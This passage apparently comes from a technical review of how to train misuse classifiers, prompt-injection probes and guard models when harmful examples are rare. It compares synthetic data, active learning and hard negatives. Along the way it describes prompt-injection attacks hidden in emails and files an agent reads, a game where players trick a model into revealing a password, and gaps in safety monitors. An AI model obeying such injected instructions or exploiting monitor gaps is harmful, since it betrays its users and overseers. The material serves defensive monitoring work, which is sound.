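If T = 1, examples of one kind cover all the others and R = 1. If T = 0.5, which is no better than guessing, every kind needs its own examples and R = K.

| Concept | Kinds | T | R from the formula | R measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 0.98 | 1.1 | about 1 |
| Harmful replies | 4 | 0.86 | 1.8 | about 2 |
| Following instructions | 6 | 0.80 | 3.0 | about 5 |

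The formula is rough. On synthetic data it came within a factor of two for eight of 13 test sets. But a team can calculate T without any real traffic, and could use it to judge whether a thousand requests about weapons will help its probe recognise cyberattacks. A probe for one kind of misuse may need few examples, while a general misuse probe could need a full set for each kind.

More synthetic data won't necessarily make a probe as good as one trained on real data. Probes trained on real examples of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on every test set, but those trained on synthetic examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. With one generator and a prompt that described only the concept, AUROC for instructions fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. Better prompts helped more than larger training sets. When a language model wrote the prompts after reading real examples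 from a test set's source, AUROC on that test set rose by up to 0.23.

The small sample sizes also don't count all the labelled data used. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by testing each probe on 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations from the same sources as the test data. A team without such a set might not do as well with 80 synthetic examples. The study also reports only AUROC on balanced test sets, which is weak evidence of recall at an FPR of 0.1%.

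### Generated data for security logs

Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI*, tested generated examples on seven security tasks with tabular data, the form Lee's session logs take. They compared SMOTE with six existing generators and their own, Nimai. Each method worked from the same real labels and added enough examples to balance the classes.

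Nimai converts an example into a sequence of codes, blanks out some of them, and uses a second network to fill them in. A decoder turns the codes back into a row of data. Blanking a few codes gives a close variant of the original, and blanking all of them gives a new example of the class.

The table shows the relative change in F1 compared with training on the real data alone, averaged over ten runs. "Unclear" means the standard deviation was at least as large as the average change.

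| Task | SMOTE | Best generator |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that hijack internet routes | +12.6% | +32.6% |
| Cryptocurrency-mining malware on household devices | +14.2% | +17.4% |
| Families of Windows malware | unclear | +14.3% |
| Malware traffic on the Tor network | unclear | +16.4% |
| Privacy categories of web cookies | +2.2% | unclear |
| Operating systems identified from traffic | unclear | unclear |

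On the seventh task, malware that changed over a year, generated data helped in eight of 12 months.

The route-hijacking result is striking because the training set had only 17 positives. But the last column shows the best of up to eight versions, chosen after the results were known, which a team can't do. On the same task, three of the existing generators clearly lowered F1, one of them by 72%. Only one generator gave a clear gain on the Tor traffic, where the classes overlap heavily. When Kanchi and colleagues mislabeled a fifth of one class in the hijacking data, two methods that had helped now lowered F1, by up to 37%.

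Two of the existing generators start from small pretrained language models such as GPT-2. One of them produced the gain on the Tor traffic, but both lowered F1 on the route-hijacking task and failed to run on most of the other tasks. The remaining generators, including Nimai, learn from the task's own data, so any advantage they have over SMOTE probably comes from a better model of the same few examples. The study doesn't compare the generators with class weights or plain copies.

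### Searching traffic for positives

A team can also have people label more real traffic. Labeling a random sample wastes most of the effort, so teams use active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which examples people label. This differs from self-training, in which the classifier assigns the labels.

OpenAI's procedure has three stages:

1. The team draws a large random sample of production traffic, masks personal information and scores every text with the latest classifier.
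2. It picks texts for labelling in three ways: at random, from those that score above a threshold for some category, and from those that score closest to 0.5.
3. It pools the picks and rebalances them using metadata, drawing from each group in proportion to the square root of its size, so that a few large groups don't dominate.

Markov and colleagues compared this with random sampling, using the same number of labels. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the researchers scored 500,000 production texts, labelled about 2,000 of them and retrained the model.

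| Category | Share of random picks | Share of active-learning picks |
|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

If these shares cover all 6,000 or so new labels, random sampling found about two hateful threats and active learning found about 40. AUPRC also rose more with active learning in every category, according to the paper's charts. The size of that improvement is uncertain for the rarest categories, because the validation set had about 5,500 production texts and a random set of that size would contain about two hateful threats.

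Active learning also changes the class mix differently from resampling. The program picks texts by their content and score, without using their labels, so the share of harmful texts among similar ones stays the same. A classifier that fits the data well therefore needs no correction for the higher prevalence, and subtracting the usual constant (here about 2.9) from every log-odds would introduce an error. The team still needs a random sample of traffic to set its threshold.

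*Gandalf the Red* (2025) is a newer example. It sorts attacks from a game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. The attacks come from a collection of more than 270,000 prompts, and some categories are rare. The researchers labelled a small random sample, trained a simple classifier on text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), and used it to suggest what to label next. For categories too rare to turn up at random, they sometimes searched for prompts whose embeddings were close to that of a chosen text. In most levels of the game, they used at most two prompts per player so that one persistent player couldn't fill the data with near-copies. Once they had enough labels, the classifier often suggested borderline cases, such as prompts that mix English with Arabic. The paper doesn't compare this method with random sampling.

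Choosing examples for labelling by classifier score will miss a new kind of misuse that the classifier confidently scores low. OpenAI's random picks could find it, but only slowly if it is rare. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a search for harmful topics missing from the training data of a guard model that the security company Sangfor runs in production. The search ranks each input by the average distance between its embedding and those of the nearest training examples. This can find normally worded requests on topics absent from training, such as help with running a gambling operation. Harmless requests on unusual topics will also be far from the training data, so people have to confirm each gap before a language model writes new examples for it. The paper considers automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable.

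A team can combine searching for new examples with generating synthetic ones. For the malware that changed over time, Kanchi and colleagues labelled between 9 and 64 new files that the classifier was unsure about and used Nimai to generate variants of them. In the month with the lowest score, F1 was 33.6 with the original data, 43.1 with data generated from old files only, and 53.9 with the newly labelled files and their variants. The last two figures varied widely between runs.

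### Harmless examples that look harmful

Class weights can't teach a classifier a distinction that is missing from its training data. In OpenAI's data, 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants" were hateful, and the classifier sometimes flagged the phrase even when it appeared alone. Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people, to make a hateful example, or an object such as a black blanket, to make a harmless one. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples, many of them built to fix such weaknesses, raised AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, but AUPRC for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding a further 60,000 labelled production examples raised AUPRC for hate to 0.843.

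Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, give the most detailed evidence on hard negatives. Their probes flag instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text an AI agent reads, such as emails and files. The negatives in the training data usually come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. A probe can then separate the classes by how far the conversation has gone or how much text the agent has just read. A classifier that used only such statistics, with no information from the model or the content, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

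Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example. A clean twin comes from the same moment of the same task as an attack, but without the injection. A look-alike has the formatting of an attack but contains a harmless notice, such as a changed meeting time. They also added other moments from clean conversations and some attacks without the formatting. The table gives medians over six language models at a threshold of 0.5.

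| | Usual probe | New classifier, usual data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications seen in training** | | | |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| AUROC, attacks against twins | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| **New applications** | | | |
| Clean twins flagged | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| AUROC, attacks against twins | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
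| Unformatted attacks flagged | 95% | 89% | 58% |

The drop from 80% to 17% overstates the effect of the data, because the first 21 points came from changing the classifier. Both versions of the new classifier used balanced class weights, so class weights alone didn't produce the rest of the drop. In the familiar applications, AUROC also rose, so the probe got better at ranking attacks above their twins. In new applications, AUROC hardly changed and the probe missed far more unformatted attacks. Most of the fall in false alarms there seems to come from generally lower scores, and a higher threshold would have had the same effect.

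A separate test shows that the choice of negatives matters as well as their number. With the usual data, the probe flagged 57% of twins. Adding clean moments from other points in the conversations lowered this to 45%, and adding each twin once lowered it to 30%. Repeating the twins until there was one for every attack lowered it to 22%. New examples and resampling therefore both helped. There were only 111 to 139 different twins per model, compared with more than 12,000 ordinary negatives.

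At a strict threshold, the matched data helped less in familiar applications and hurt detection in new ones. When the threshold flagged 1% of normal traffic in the training applications, the new classifier caught 91% of successful attacks in familiar applications with the usual data and 95% with the matched data. In new applications, with a threshold set on their own normal traffic, the probe trained on the usual data caught 87% and the one trained on the matched data caught 74%. All the data come from one simulated environment that often reuses the attacker's bank account or email address, so a probe could partly rely on recognising those details.

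Difficult harmless examples can't replace ordinary ones. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the only harmless examples used to train one guard model were versions of safe requests containing a word associated with harm. The model gave scores near 1 to between 7% and 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts. The threshold had to rise to 0.9995 to control false alarms, and recall fell to 40%. Adding ordinary harmless prompts restored performance. Using versions of 1,500 safe requests with harm-related words, instead of 450, brought no further gain.

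### TWGuard's harmful rewrites

Chu and colleagues tested harmful examples instead, using 633 harmful rewrites of harmless prompts. The language model wrote three versions of each of 882 prompts from the chat log, and people kept only those they judged harmful. The balanced version of TWGuard already included these rewrites, so they trained another balanced version without them to test their effect. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published rates.

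| | Without rewrites | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,078 | 2,336 |
| FPR | 1.7% (9 false alarms) | 0.9% (5 false alarms) |
| Recall | 97.7% (3 missed) | 96.2% (5 missed) |
| AUPRC | 0.952 | 0.950 |

The rewrites nearly halved the false-positive rate, but the test set is so small that this is a difference of only four false alarms, which could easily be chance. The model with rewrites also missed two more harmful prompts, and AUPRC hardly changed. Slightly raising the threshold on the model without rewrites might have had the same effect.

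When Chu and colleagues added the rewrites, they also more than doubled the number of harmless examples, from 543 to 1,168, to keep the classes balanced. The extra harmless examples alone could have reduced the false alarms. The test does measure performance on real prompts, since the published counts imply that all 633 rewrites went into the training set.

### What could the same labels have bought?

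Adding new examples can look better than rebalancing simply because someone paid for more labels. Reweighting and resampling need no new labels, but a person has to check each generated example if the team wants clean labels. The table shows how many texts people had to read for each positive they found.

| Source | Texts read per positive |
|---|---|
| Taiwanese chat log, after automatic filters | 19 |
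| Taiwanese bulletin board, after automatic filters | 3.2 |
| Harmful rewrites of Taiwanese prompts | 4.2 |
| OpenAI's traffic, at random | 29 |
| OpenAI's traffic, with active learning | 2.5 |

The two projects define harm differently, so only rows from the same project are comparable. Chu and colleagues could get between four and five rewrites for the cost of one positive from the filtered chat log. But the chat-log prompt came from a real user, and their experiments don't show how many rewrites would be as useful for training.

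None of these studies compares new examples, reweighting and resampling while keeping the number of human labels the same. Markov and colleagues hold the number of labels fixed, but they compare two ways of choosing texts and don't test whether reweighting the randomly chosen ones would close the gap. Kanchi and colleagues start every method from the same labels, but their main alternative is SMOTE. Kale and Vishwanath get free labels from a simulation, and they compare different harmless examples under the same class weights.

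The training sets in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* come closest to a fair test of copying against rewriting. One guard model trained on 450 harmful requests, repeated to make 1,350 examples, and another trained on three versions of each request, also making 1,350. Both used the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. In an early run with harmless prompts from a different source, the guard trained on copies did worse than it had before any training, and the paper reports no such failure for the guard trained on rewritten requests. This slightly favours rewriting, but the run is weak evidence of how the two methods compare in normal use because the unsuitable harmless prompts had pushed every model's threshold above 0.99.
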